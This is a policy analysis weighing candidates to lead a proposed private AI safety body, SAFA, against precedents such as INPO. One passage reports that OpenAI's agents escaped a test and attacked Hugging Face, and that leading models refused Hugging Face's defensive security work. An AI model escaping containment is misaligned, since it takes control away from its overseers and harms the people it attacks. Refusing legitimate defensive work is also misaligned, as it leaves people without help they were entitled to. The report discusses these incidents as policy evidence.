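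The most promising precedent for SAFA comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and raise standards. Their executives chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral, as its first president. Wilkinson had commanded the *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear-powered submarine. He knew reactors and the discipline of running them, and he had made his career in the Navy rather than at the utilities he would have to criticize. He combined independence with technical authority, which would be difficult for a candidate in AI because no equivalent of the nuclear Navy has trained experts outside the companies.

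Wilkinson led INPO until 1984. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, and INPO built up a staff of inspectors, some on loan from the utilities, much as Thomas proposes for AI. Nuclear plants became considerably safer over the following decade, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

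INPO looks like a model for SAFA because it had no legal power to fine a utility or close a plant, but it relied on the utilities' mutual insurance company and the NRC. The insurer required its members to belong to INPO, so leaving would have been expensive. The NRC could shut a plant down, and sometimes INPO needed it to. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the NRC closed the plant in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's second president, Zack Pate, then sent the owner's leaders a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president both left.

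The utilities also had more reason to help one another than AI companies do. Most had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew, and another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. A disaster at one AI company might bring strict rules for the whole industry too, but a smaller failure could send its customers to a rival. SAFA could therefore find a leader as well qualified as Wilkinson and still be much weaker than INPO. Persuading insurers or government buyers to require compliance with SAFA's standards would make up part of the difference, and would be one of the most useful things its first chief executive could do.

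## Sriram Krishnan: his record and his fit for the post

Krishnan is the only candidate the three companies reportedly approached, although the evidence for the approach is thin. He spent most of his career developing consumer software and investing in technology companies, then worked in the White House for about eighteen months. He has never run a regulator, and he has no public record of testing AI models.

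### From Microsoft to the White House

Krishnan grew up in India and moved to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft, on a visa for employees transferred from abroad, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). He stayed in Seattle for just over six years. His official biography, the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*, credits him with helping to shape Microsoft's cloud service, Windows Azure; Facebook's Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps; and Twitter's home timeline. He also worked at Snap and Yahoo. In product jobs like these, a manager decides what the software should do and gets engineers to build it.

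In 2021 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, where he invested in consumer and social media start-ups. He was involved in the firm's $400 million contribution to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 and then helped Musk reorganize the company, according to 金融界's *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026). He later moved to the firm's cryptocurrency team and opened its London office in 2023.

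Trump named Krishnan senior policy adviser on AI in December 2024, and part of Trump's own movement objected. Krishnan had urged the government to lift the limits on how many people from any one country can get green cards. Laura Loomer and Matt Gaetz, two far-right critics of visas for foreign technology workers, attacked the appointment. Axios attributed the outcry to anti-Indian racism as well as to his views on immigration. Musk defended him, and so did Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley. The dispute had almost nothing to do with AI, but *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026), an article in *The American Conservative*, still mentioned it when Krishnan announced his departure eighteen months later.

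### The AI Action Plan and the access agreements

Krishnan worked under David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar. Their main product was America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Accounts differ on Krishnan's share in it. 金融界 reports that he led the drafting, while the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that tracks industry influence on government, lists him only among those involved. Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, did much of the writing, and three officials senior to both men, including Sacks, signed it.

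On regulation, the plan mostly called for removing rules. Federal agencies were to find and repeal those that held back AI. Agencies that handed out AI-related money were to give less to states whose AI laws might interfere. The Federal Trade Commission was to review investigations begun under President Biden, in case they overburdened AI companies.

The plan was more positive about testing. It assigned CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It also backed testing facilities and research into how to measure AI systems. But it did not require developers to hand over their models, and a bad result would not have prevented a release.

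Krishnan has not always emphasized testing. At a Politico event in September 2025, he named three core aims of the plan: building data centers and power supplies, giving American companies the resources to produce the leading models, and getting the world to use American technology instead of Chinese. Ten months later, after the government had begun intervening in releases, he recommended the plan for its attention to risk. Both descriptions are fair to the text, and his emphasis changed after the administration's priorities did.

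He also worked on the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and Brady calls him instrumental in writing it. The national law that the administration wanted in their place would cover what Krishnan calls the "four Cs" (creators, communities, children and censorship), but not the safety of frontier models.

The May 2026 access agreements are the part of his record closest to SAFA's planned work. CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI would let it evaluate their models before release and study them afterwards. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with the office in August 2024, so by May all three of SAFA's founders had one.

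Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan helped broker the agreements and that they give the government a 30-day review window. The 30-day window may instead come from the June 2 executive order. If Constantin is right about his role, Krishnan helped persuade competing companies to show outsiders their unreleased models when no law required it, which is much like what SAFA's chief executive would have to do.

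The companies had other reasons to agree. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in April with its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *The times they are a-changin’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the administration was moving toward a possible federal licensing regime by mid-May. A company that volunteered for testing could hope to avoid something stricter. Krishnan was negotiating for a government that could cause trouble for any company that refused, an advantage he would not have at SAFA.

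### What he ruled out and what he would accept

On July 3, around the time he left office, Krishnan told the Financial Times that "There will not be an FDA for AI." The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. He said an agency that made companies hire lawyers before every release would be "sand in the gears" and was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Inside the administration, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had called for FDA-style approval of models, Lawfare reports.

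Krishnan was specifically rejecting a central government agency to which companies must apply for permission. He objected to the delay, the legal cost and the danger of officials "picking winners and losers". A private body could cause all three problems too, and the last might be worse if competitors wrote the rules. But his promise was about what Trump's government would do, so it did not rule out a body like SAFA.

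In an interview with the lawyer John Quinn on July 28 (Law Disrupted, *Inside White House AI Policy*), Krishnan described the kind of government review he would accept. Companies with the most capable models should warn the government before releasing them, so that the people who protect power plants, banks and hospitals can look for weaknesses "maybe a few days before the people who wish us harm do". The review would be voluntary and cover very few models, mainly those with advanced hacking abilities.

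Krishnan's review is much narrower than the one Hassabis had proposed two weeks earlier. Hassabis wanted up to 30 days, and his reviewers would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Krishnan's review would give defenders time to repair their own systems. It would not necessarily show whether the model itself was safe to release, because a government can fix a hole in a bank's software without learning how the model behaves unsupervised.

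Quinn asked whether the government could block a release after seeing a model. Krishnan called this "a bit of a moot discussion", because in his experience the labs and the government were "super collaborative" and had the same goals. Yet the export controls on Anthropic and the changes to OpenAI's Sol model had come the previous month, and both companies had complained about them. Ball, Krishnan's former colleague, described the White House's handling of Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. So something fairly close to what Krishnan said would never happen had already happened, without a law or a published threshold.

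Krishnan may have been avoiding criticism of friends in an administration he had just left. Even so, this is his most worrying answer for anyone considering him for SAFA, because a chief executive who believes that developers and their examiners always want the same thing has little reason to prepare for disagreements between them.

His view of industry standards bodies is more encouraging for the three companies. He called Hassabis's plan "a wonderful proposal" and compared it to the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade group, whose film ratings kept the government from judging films itself. He argued that the industry is best placed to do the work because it has the talent and computing power. He wanted allied countries to have a role, but opposed giving an international body control over American AI.

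Krishnan told Quinn that he had misread Hassabis's proposal, but Krishnan's own version leaves out the federal oversight and the plan to eventually make the tests compulsory. Film ratings have neither feature. The SAFA that emerged in September, which is private and apparently voluntary, looks more like what Krishnan described in July than like Hassabis's proposal.

Jack Valenti, the MPAA president whom Krishnan mentioned, is a closer precedent for him than any of the regulators. Valenti left President Johnson's White House in 1966 to run the association and introduced the ratings two years later. Studios did not have to submit their films, but most cinemas enforced the ratings and many would not show an unrated film, so enforcement did not depend on the studios' goodwill. SAFA would need large customers or cloud providers to enforce its standards in the same way. Valenti was also the studios'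 chief lobbyist throughout his time at the association. People could tolerate that in a system that advised parents about swearing and nudity, but they would be less likely to tolerate it in one that judged whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Anthropic, AI risk and David Sacks

Krishnan worked so closely with Sacks that people often assume they hold the same opinions. Sacks has been openly hostile to Anthropic, and in October 2025 he accused it of using fear to steer regulation in its own favor. But Krishnan's remarks to Quinn about the company were friendly. He said Anthropic had told the administration about Mythos a week or two before it announced Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use the model to find and repair weaknesses. He also mentioned that the government felt "caught by surprise", but attributed that point to Sacks.

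The phrase "let Silicon Valley cook", which often appears in accounts of Krishnan's views, is Sacks's. Krishnan credits him each time but quotes it with approval, so it is reasonable to assume they share the sentiment. They differ more over the standards body. Both have praised film ratings as a model, but Sacks offered them as an alternative to the FINRA approach, while Krishnan used them to recommend Hassabis's plan.

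Krishnan's own statements about people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are much less friendly. He told Quinn that the Biden administration had "purely focused on existential risks" and that this was the wrong way to run a race with China. At a summit in India in 2026, he said that the European Union should be "less focused on doomerism", according to the Revolving Door Project. Many of the researchers SAFA would want to hire entered the field because of the concerns he dismissed.

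He has also been careless about the details of safety legislation. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Krishnan told Quinn that it would in effect have made open-source models illegal, because chief executives would have faced "personal criminal liability". But the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed relied on civil penalties, and legislators had already removed a criminal penalty for false statements to regulators. Open-source developers did have reason to fear lawsuits over what other people did with their models. Anyone can misremember a bill in conversation, but the mistake matters a little more for someone who might write rules for the same companies.

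His account of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, shows what he tends to notice. He acknowledged that it was perhaps one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, but he spent most of his time on how Hugging Face defended itself. The leading closed models had refused to help because the work looked like hacking, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and modify. Krishnan concluded that America needs better open-weight models and that closed ones refuse too often. Those are sensible lessons, and a safety body that ignored them would make poor rules. But SAFA's chief executive would also have to ask how the agents got out and when OpenAI should have told people.

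### His departure and the $500 million fund

Krishnan announced on June 6 that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason but said he wanted to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" related to AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Constantin reports that he planned to start an outside institution to influence AI policy. He would also remain an adviser to the administration, according to a Bloomberg story summarized in PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*.

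金融界, without naming a source, attributes his exit to the trouble that the light-touch policy he had helped write ran into after Mythos, when Treasury Secretary Bessent and other senior officials stepped in. This fits what Kahn wrote in May, that Bessent and Wiles were taking AI policy away from Sacks, Krishnan and their colleague Michael Kratsios. But Krishnan may simply have wanted to return to business, as many of Trump's technology advisers did before the November elections.

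In the July interview he was deliberately vague about his plans. On October 7, about two weeks after the first report on SAFA's candidates, The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* cited three people familiar with the matter who said he was raising about $500 million to invest in established AI companies, at the growth stage or later.

金融界's longer account adds that Krishnan would be the fund's only general partner, the person who chooses and manages its investments. The fund would focus on American companies, especially in national security and cybersecurity, and look for businesses that could work with the government. Possible backers included university endowments. Two people said that the fund was still being prepared, with no fixed date for its launch or first closing, when investors formally commit their money. One said the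 fund planned to start investing before the end of the year. The account does not mention the policy institution, so he may have dropped or postponed that idea.

The fund does not formally end his candidacy. 金融界's account does not connect the fund with SAFA, and there is no public sign that he has withdrawn or that the companies have ruled him out. Three people said that he had considered starting a fund before he joined the administration, so the fund is not necessarily a response to the search.

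In practice he would find it very hard to do both jobs. Investors in a venture fund usually commit their money for about ten years, and they often have the right to stop new investments if the named manager leaves. A fund with only one general partner has nobody to take over. Krishnan could give up the fund before the first closing with little harm to anyone but himself. After that, leaving would break a promise to his investors. He might have time to be SAFA's part-time chair, but he would then be investing in the industry whose standards he oversaw, a conflict of interest that needs its own legal and financial analysis. The news makes it considerably less likely that he will be SAFA's chief executive.

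### How he measures up against the five criteria

If Krishnan put the fund aside, he would bring SAFA real advantages in dealing with companies and the present administration. His weaknesses are mostly in independence and building an organization, which should count most in choosing a chief executive.

The best argument for his **independence** is that none of his known employers is a founder of SAFA. He built his career at companies that compete with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he served in a government that was willing to confront two of them. But Kahn's account suggests that Krishnan was losing influence by the time of those confrontations, so they may not be much evidence of his own independence. There is no well-documented case of him ruling against a powerful technology company and standing by the decision. He also appears to want to work as an AI investor in the future. According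 to 金融界, one prospective backer told The Information that his experience would be valuable to companies trying to succeed under complicated regulation. People would pay for that experience partly because he gets on well with both companies and officials, and a few harsh rulings at SAFA could damage those relationships.

His **technical authority** would be enough for part of the job. He has worked with engineers for most of his career, and when the Chinese model DeepSeek caused alarm in January 2025, White House officials called him in to explain the model before he had been sworn in. He could probably follow a dispute over a test and ask good questions. But he could not settle it on his own reputation, because engineers at Anthropic or Google have no particular reason to defer to him on whether a test for deception works. A strong scientific adviser could make up for much of this if Krishnan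 accepted the adviser's findings even when they were inconvenient.

His **standing with both parties** is weaker than his White House title suggests. Khanna's support in 2024 helps somewhat, but Khanna was defending an immigrant's appointment rather than endorsing the policies that followed. Democrats could point to the order against state AI laws. They might also hold his old firm against him, since Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump group for the 2024 campaign. On the right, he has enemies over immigration, and his friends in the administration may not be the officials who now make its AI policy. Public opinion has also moved away from him. In a poll that Kahn cites, two-thirds of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

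He does best on **bringing in other companies**, which would be his most useful qualification in SAFA's first year. Zuckerberg wanted appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach, and Krishnan helped write that approach and used to work at Facebook. He also knows Musk well, and xAI was one of the companies in the May agreements. Open-source developers, who fear that SAFA will shut them out, would have a chief executive who often praises open-weight models. But Meta and xAI might join because they expected him to ask very little of them. A standard that every company accepts because it changes nothing would be worse than a demanding one that only three accept, since customers and officials might mistake it for evidence of safety. To find out whether he would demand more, interviewers could ask him before any appointment which requirement he would refuse to drop even if Meta threatened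 to leave.

The evidence that he can **build an organization** is mixed. He opened Andreessen Horowitz's London office, and in the White House he helped produce a government-wide plan in about six months. The London office closed shortly after he left the firm in November 2024. That is weak evidence against him, because the firm was moving its cryptocurrency work back to the United States, where Trump's election had made policy friendlier. Still, he has not yet founded an institution that outlasted his involvement. Raising $500 million would show that he can attract money, but a small team can run a fund of that size. Staffing SAFA would be harder, because he would have to persuade specialists to turn down much higher pay at the companies they would judge.

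## Arati Prabhakar and the other people considered

Arati Prabhakar has much of the experience Krishnan lacks. She ran two federal technology agencies and then served as President Biden's science adviser while his administration wrote its AI policy. 李 does not say which post the working group was considering her for, or whether anyone had contacted her.

### From computer chips to the Pentagon

Prabhakar was born in New Delhi, grew up mostly in Texas and earned a doctorate in applied physics. According to Margonelli's interview with her, *How does this country do big things?* (2023), Prabhakar's first job in Washington was a 1984 fellowship at the office that advised Congress on technology, where she worked on a report about microelectronics research. She then spent seven years at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, and became the founding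 director of its microelectronics office.

In 1993 President Clinton put Prabhakar, then 34, in charge of NIST, the standards agency that is now CAISI's parent. NIST develops measurement methods and publishes technical standards, but it has almost no power to make companies follow them. Companies mostly adopt its work because it is useful and they trust it, and SAFA would have to rely on the same motives. NIST also shared the cost of risky industrial research with companies, through a program that grew several-fold in Prabhakar's first two years. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, many of them tried to abolish the program as a subsidy to business. The program survived, so she has led a standards agency through a partisan fight over whether it was too close to industry.

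She left in 1997 for the private sector, where she was chief technology officer of a materials manufacturer and then an investor at U.S. Venture Partners from 2001 to 2011. She backed start-ups in semiconductors and clean energy, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Arati Prabhakar*, a speaker biography. The firm's investments included Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Republicans made Solyndra a symbol of wasteful spending, and some would probably bring it up again if she took a prominent job.

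Prabhakar returned to DARPA in 2012 and was its director under President Obama until January 2017. The agency had a budget of nearly $3 billion and only a couple of hundred government employees. It hires specialists for a few years at a time to choose and manage research that universities and companies carry out. SAFA could hire in a similar way if it could not match the laboratories' pay, since some engineers would accept a lower salary for three years of unusual work. While Prabhakar was director, DARPA ran a contest in which computers found and repaired software flaws without human help, ten years before Anthropic's Mythos made that ability a political issue.

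### The voluntary commitments of 2023

Prabhakar became Biden's science adviser and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her office had no legal authority over AI companies. She told Margonelli that it initiated the May 4, 2023, meeting with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Vice President Kamala Harris chaired it and told them they had a moral as well as a legal duty to make sure their products were safe before release. The executives agreed to work toward a set of public promises. Three of the four companies are now planning SAFA.

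On July 21 seven companies accepted eight commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Amazon, Meta and Inflection had joined the original four. The most important commitment for SAFA's purposes was to test models for security before release, partly with the help of independent experts, which Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists first. The companies also promised to:

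- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model;
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- use AI on large social problems.

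Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined the following year, bringing the total to 16.

The commitments were easy to accept. Those that referred to particular models covered only models more powerful than the ones already on the market. They set no common test or passing score, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their word. KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reports that Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, acknowledged there was no defined remedy if a company broke a promise, though he said the government would use every lever it had. Prabhakar also told Margonelli that the commitments would not "take all the problems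 off the table".

Companies kept the promises unevenly. In 2025 a group of researchers led by Jennifer Wang graded the 16 signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights. Some companies may have had good security that they did not describe, so the low figure is better evidence of secrecy than of carelessness. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still counted the commitments among the foundations for a national safety system. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year, though it does not single out the 2023 promises.

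SAFA's plan to turn voluntary promises into specific standards would complete a job that Prabhakar helped start. She would know from experience which promises the companies had kept vague, and perhaps why.

### Biden's executive order

While the companies were negotiating, Prabhakar's office was also working on an executive order, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Several parts of the White House drafted it, so she was only partly responsible for it. She said her office contributed to AI policy by getting the White House to pay attention and then supplying "technical ground truth" about what the technology could do.

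Unlike the commitments, the order had some legal force. Under the Defense Production Act, it required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. Thomas later chose the same number as the starting threshold for his AI version of FINRA. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it. But companies didn't need a license, and they could still sell a model that did badly in safety tests.

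The order also required NIST to develop better methods for testing AI, and the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute there to do much of the work. Other parts dealt with privacy, discrimination and jobs. Federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, a rule meant to make it harder to build a biological weapon.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day Prabhakar left office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for the reports from developers but had not finished it. The AI Safety Institute continued as CAISI. The companies' promises also outlasted the order because a president cannot revoke voluntary commitments, although a company can quietly stop honoring them.

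### What Prabhakar has said about regulation

Krishnan compared a regulator to sand in the gears, while Prabhakar prefers a comparison with brakes on a car. Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023) reports that she used it in July 2023 to argue that regulation would not give China an advantage. In prepared remarks for Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023), an event at the Carnegie Endowment, she compared AI to medicine before clinical trials, when anyone could sell a potion and nobody knew what it would do. She pointed out that users had broken many of the developers' safeguards within days or weeks of release.

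She also defined catastrophe more broadly than most people who work on frontier safety. An attack on a power grid could cause one within weeks, but she thought false information could do so over years and discrimination over decades. If she led SAFA, she might therefore want to widen its work beyond the security tests the companies have in mind. That would please some critics of the industry but give a new organization more work than it could manage.

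Since leaving government, Prabhakar has been a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, and a persistent critic of the Trump administration. In July 2025 she filed a brief supporting the states suing over its freeze on federal funding. That autumn, a draft leaked of the order against state AI laws that Krishnan helped to write. Prabhakar objected that the administration told states to leave the matter to Washington and then opposed every federal measure. She told Fast Company that this "just makes no sense whatsoever", according to Briefly's *'Huge red flag'*.

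Prabhakar's fullest recent statement is *America Needs Better AI Ambitions* (2025), an essay she wrote with Ramzanali, her former chief of staff. It calls for public money for standards, testing and research, and argues that AI will not produce better medicines, schools or weather forecasts without government help. The two also want to stop what they call the administration's "destruction" of the agencies that would do the work.

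Prabhakar co-wrote that essay, so she would be an odd choice to lead a private body with no government oversight, but she could do it without contradicting herself. In 2023 she treated voluntary promises as a first step while her colleagues prepared an order and talked to Congress about a law. Hassabis and Amodei both wanted a larger federal role than SAFA's current design allows, so her views are closer to theirs than to the plan their companies ended up with. She might reasonably ask the three companies to support a law as a condition of taking the job.

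### How Prabhakar measures up

Prabhakar looks more independent of the founders than Krishnan does. She is not known to have worked for any of them, and her decade in venture capital ended in 2011, though her present investments are not public. But she has never had to punish a company. At NIST and DARPA she mostly offered money or help, and in the White House she relied on persuasion. She has criticized the industry in an essay, but ruling against a company that provides a third of SAFA's budget would be much harder.

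Prabhakar is an engineer who has managed engineers for much of her career, and she belongs to the National Academy of Engineering. That should help her recognize good technical staff and win their respect. But her research was on semiconductors, so she would need a specialist's advice on whether a test for deception works.

The three presidents who appointed her were all Democrats. The Senate confirmed her in 2022 by 56 votes to 40, so at least six Republicans supported her, but that was before her attacks on the present administration. This partisan record is her most serious weakness, because SAFA would need federal officials to grant security clearances and agree on a division of work with CAISI. Her knowledge of NIST may also be less useful than it looks. The testing office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources*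 (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. SAFA's chief executive might therefore have to settle the division of work with Trump's staff instead of NIST.

As evidence that she can bring in other companies, she can point to the growth from four companies in May 2023 to 15 that September. The 15 included Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives reportedly opposed the administration's plan for a regulator in 2026. But as with Krishnan's access agreements, the companies were dealing with a government that could have imposed something stricter. The commitments also required so little that Meta's signature does not show it would accept a demanding standard from her.

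Most of Prabhakar's experience building organizations comes from agencies that already existed. The exceptions are the microelectronics office at DARPA, whose successor still operates, and Actuate, a small research non-profit she founded in 2019. She has still shown more ability to build an organization than Krishnan has. If that ability and independence matter most, she is the stronger candidate for chief executive, provided the companies can find another way to deal with the White House.

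### Condoleezza Rice

Rice was President George W. Bush's national security adviser and then his secretary of state from 2005 to 2009. 李 does not link her or David Friedberg to a particular post, but chair would suit her record better than chief executive, because she has spent decades negotiating with governments and powerful institutions and has no background in testing software. She has also managed a large organization, as Stanford University's provost in the 1990s, and made enemies among the faculty by closing a budget deficit.

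In 2020 Rice became director of the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford. She also helps lead a Stanford project that explains new technologies, including AI, to policymakers. Her connection to C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses and governments, is more awkward. She joined its board in 2009 and was still a director in 2025, and the company has had a sales partnership with Google's cloud business. If she remains on the board, SAFA would have to address the connection before she could take part in decisions about Google.

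Her best qualification is that foreign ministers would take her calls. As a former secretary of state, she could at least get SAFA a hearing from allies reluctant to accept its standards. The obvious objection is that, while in office before the invasion of Iraq, she warned the public about a nuclear program that inspectors later found was not active. SAFA might one day ask people to believe that a model is dangerous without publishing all the evidence, and some would remember her warnings about Iraq.

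Despite her Republican credentials, Rice might not be welcome in the Trump White House either. In October 2016 she said that Trump should withdraw from the presidential race. She has not regularly criticized him since, so this may matter less than it once did.

### David Friedberg

Friedberg is the only one of the six who has built and sold a technology company. He was an early Google employee who left to found the Climate Corporation, which used weather data to sell insurance to farmers and later sold them software. Monsanto bought it in 2013 for roughly $1 billion. He then set up the Production Board, which creates and invests in companies, mostly in food and farming. He has been running one of them, the plant-breeding company Ohalo.

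Friedberg's experience in insurance could be useful to SAFA, because someone who has priced unusual risks might be able to persuade insurers to back it, as the utilities' insurer backed INPO. He also knows how to hire technical people and get a product to customers, and the job would require both.

Independence is the main problem. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and other investors put $300 million into the Production Board in 2021. Anthropic and OpenAI would have reason to ask whether an early Google employee whose firm took Alphabet's money could rule fairly on a dispute between them and Google. If Alphabet still has that stake, selling some of his own shares would not solve this, because Alphabet would still own part of his firm.

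Friedberg is also a host of *All-In*, the podcast on which Sacks mocked the FINRA approach in September. The podcast co-hosted the July 2025 event at which Trump promoted his AI Action Plan. As Sacks's regular co-host, Friedberg would find it easier than Prabhakar to get a meeting with Republicans. He may not share Sacks's opinion of SAFA, since the hosts often argue with one another. Like Krishnan, though, he might reassure Meta by asking for very little.

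### Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano

李 links Barnes and Christiano to the post of scientific adviser, and both know far more about testing AI than the other candidates. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, a non-profit that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own and whether that ability could make them dangerous. METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so Barnes has dealt with practical problems that SAFA would face, such as developers giving testers too little time or access.

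But METR is the sort of organization that might apply to SAFA for approval as an auditor. If Barnes advised SAFA while running METR, she would help set the qualifications for her own organization and its competitors. She could leave METR, which would do METR some harm, or stay out of decisions about auditors, in which case SAFA would lose her advice on one of the subjects she knows best.

Christiano led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, where he helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgments of their answers. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from acting against human wishes. He joined the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 as its head of safety. Some people in Washington distrust him because he has said publicly that AI could well end in catastrophe. Engineers would be more likely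 to respect his judgment of a test, even if they thought his forecasts were too gloomy.

The two affiliations 李 reports tie him to rival developers. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and it owned about a quarter of the company after a reorganization in October 2025. A member of its board therefore helps to govern one of the developers whose models SAFA would judge. He was also one of the first trustees of the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board, a role he gave up when he joined the government. He clearly has ties to the founders, but his links to two rivals might make each of them less worried that he favors the other.

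His advice to CAISI could help SAFA avoid duplicating the government's tests, but he would be advising both organizations while they negotiated over who should test what. The PBS News report adds another difficulty. If the center's staff answer to the White House, even informally, a developer might wonder whether officials there will learn what it tells SAFA's adviser.

Barnes and Christiano are not fully independent choices. Both came from OpenAI, and METR began as a project inside Christiano's research center before becoming a separate organization. The working group was looking in a small circle, probably because few people outside the companies have done this work. If the group wanted someone from outside that circle, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute would be sensible places to look.

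### What the three posts would involve

SAFA has not published a description of its posts, but similar organizations usually divide the work in much the same way. A chair leads the board, which approves the budget and hires or dismisses the chief executive. The chief executive runs the staff and makes the daily decisions. A scientific adviser judges whether the methods are sound and normally has authority over a few assistants at most.

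In the earlier example of a founding company that disputes a failed test, the adviser would review how the staff ran the test, perhaps ask them to repeat it, and say whether the result is reliable. SAFA's chief executive would decide whether to publish the finding, delay it or negotiate changes to the model. If the company's chief executive called the chair to complain, the chair would have to listen politely and make sure the board did not punish SAFA's chief executive for an honest decision.

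An adviser can be right and still be ignored, so SAFA would be wise to publish the adviser's opinion whenever the chief executive rejects it. A chief executive can win an argument and lose the job a month later. A chair who depends on the founders can undo the work of the other two without ever discussing a test, so it would be a mistake to choose the chair mainly for fame and assume that only the chief executive needs to be independent.

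Combining the posts of chair and chief executive would leave nobody to protect the chief executive from an angry founder. It would also save money and speed up decisions, which might make it tempting in SAFA's first year.

### Prabhakar and Rice as a team

One plausible combination is Prabhakar as chief executive and Rice as chair. There is no evidence that the working group proposed this pairing, but it shows how much a second person can add.

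| Criterion | Prabhakar as chief executive | Rice as chair | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the funders | No known job with a founder, but no record of punishing companies | Wealth and reputation that do not depend on SAFA; possible conflict through C3 AI | Proof that either would rule against a founder |
| Technical authority | Has led large technical staffs | Little | Expertise in testing models |
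| Standing with both US parties | Good with Democrats | Good with many Republicans | A friend in the Trump White House |
| Ability to bring in companies outside the founding three | Helped bring Meta and Nvidia into the 2023 commitments | Access to executives and foreign governments | A reason for Meta to accept stricter rules |
| Ability to build an organization | NIST, DARPA and two smaller start-ups | Stanford and the Hoover Institution | Experience of building quickly on private money |

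The pair would do best on the two criteria that matter most. Prabhakar could hire the staff and draft the first standards while Rice kept the founders at a distance, and neither woman needs the job to build her reputation. A scientific adviser could provide much of the technical expertise they lack. Barnes would be the better of the two possible advisers if she left METR, because she has tested models for several years and would not be helping to govern OpenAI.

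Pairing a Democrat with a Republican can reassure Congress, but its political value is limited because the officials whose cooperation SAFA needs first work for Trump, and both women have publicly opposed him. Krishnan could help with those officials as an unpaid envoy, or as chair in place of Rice if he gave up his fund. As chair, however, he would be responsible for protecting Prabhakar from the founders, and he told Quinn that companies and government had the same goals.

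The pair would also have little to offer Zuckerberg. They would have to win Meta over with a seat on the board, a fair procedure and perhaps pressure from insurers or large customers. That would take longer than choosing a leader Meta already likes, but SAFA would be freer to set a standard that Meta might fail.

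## Conflicts of interest, appointment and dismissal

A person has a conflict of interest when something they want for themselves, or owe to someone else, could influence their decisions at work. The conflict exists even if they decide honestly. Federal law makes it a crime for government officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, but that law would not cover the staff of a purely private body. SAFA would need its own rules, in its charter and in its leader's contract, and the companies whose models it would judge are drafting those documents.

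### Finding the conflicts

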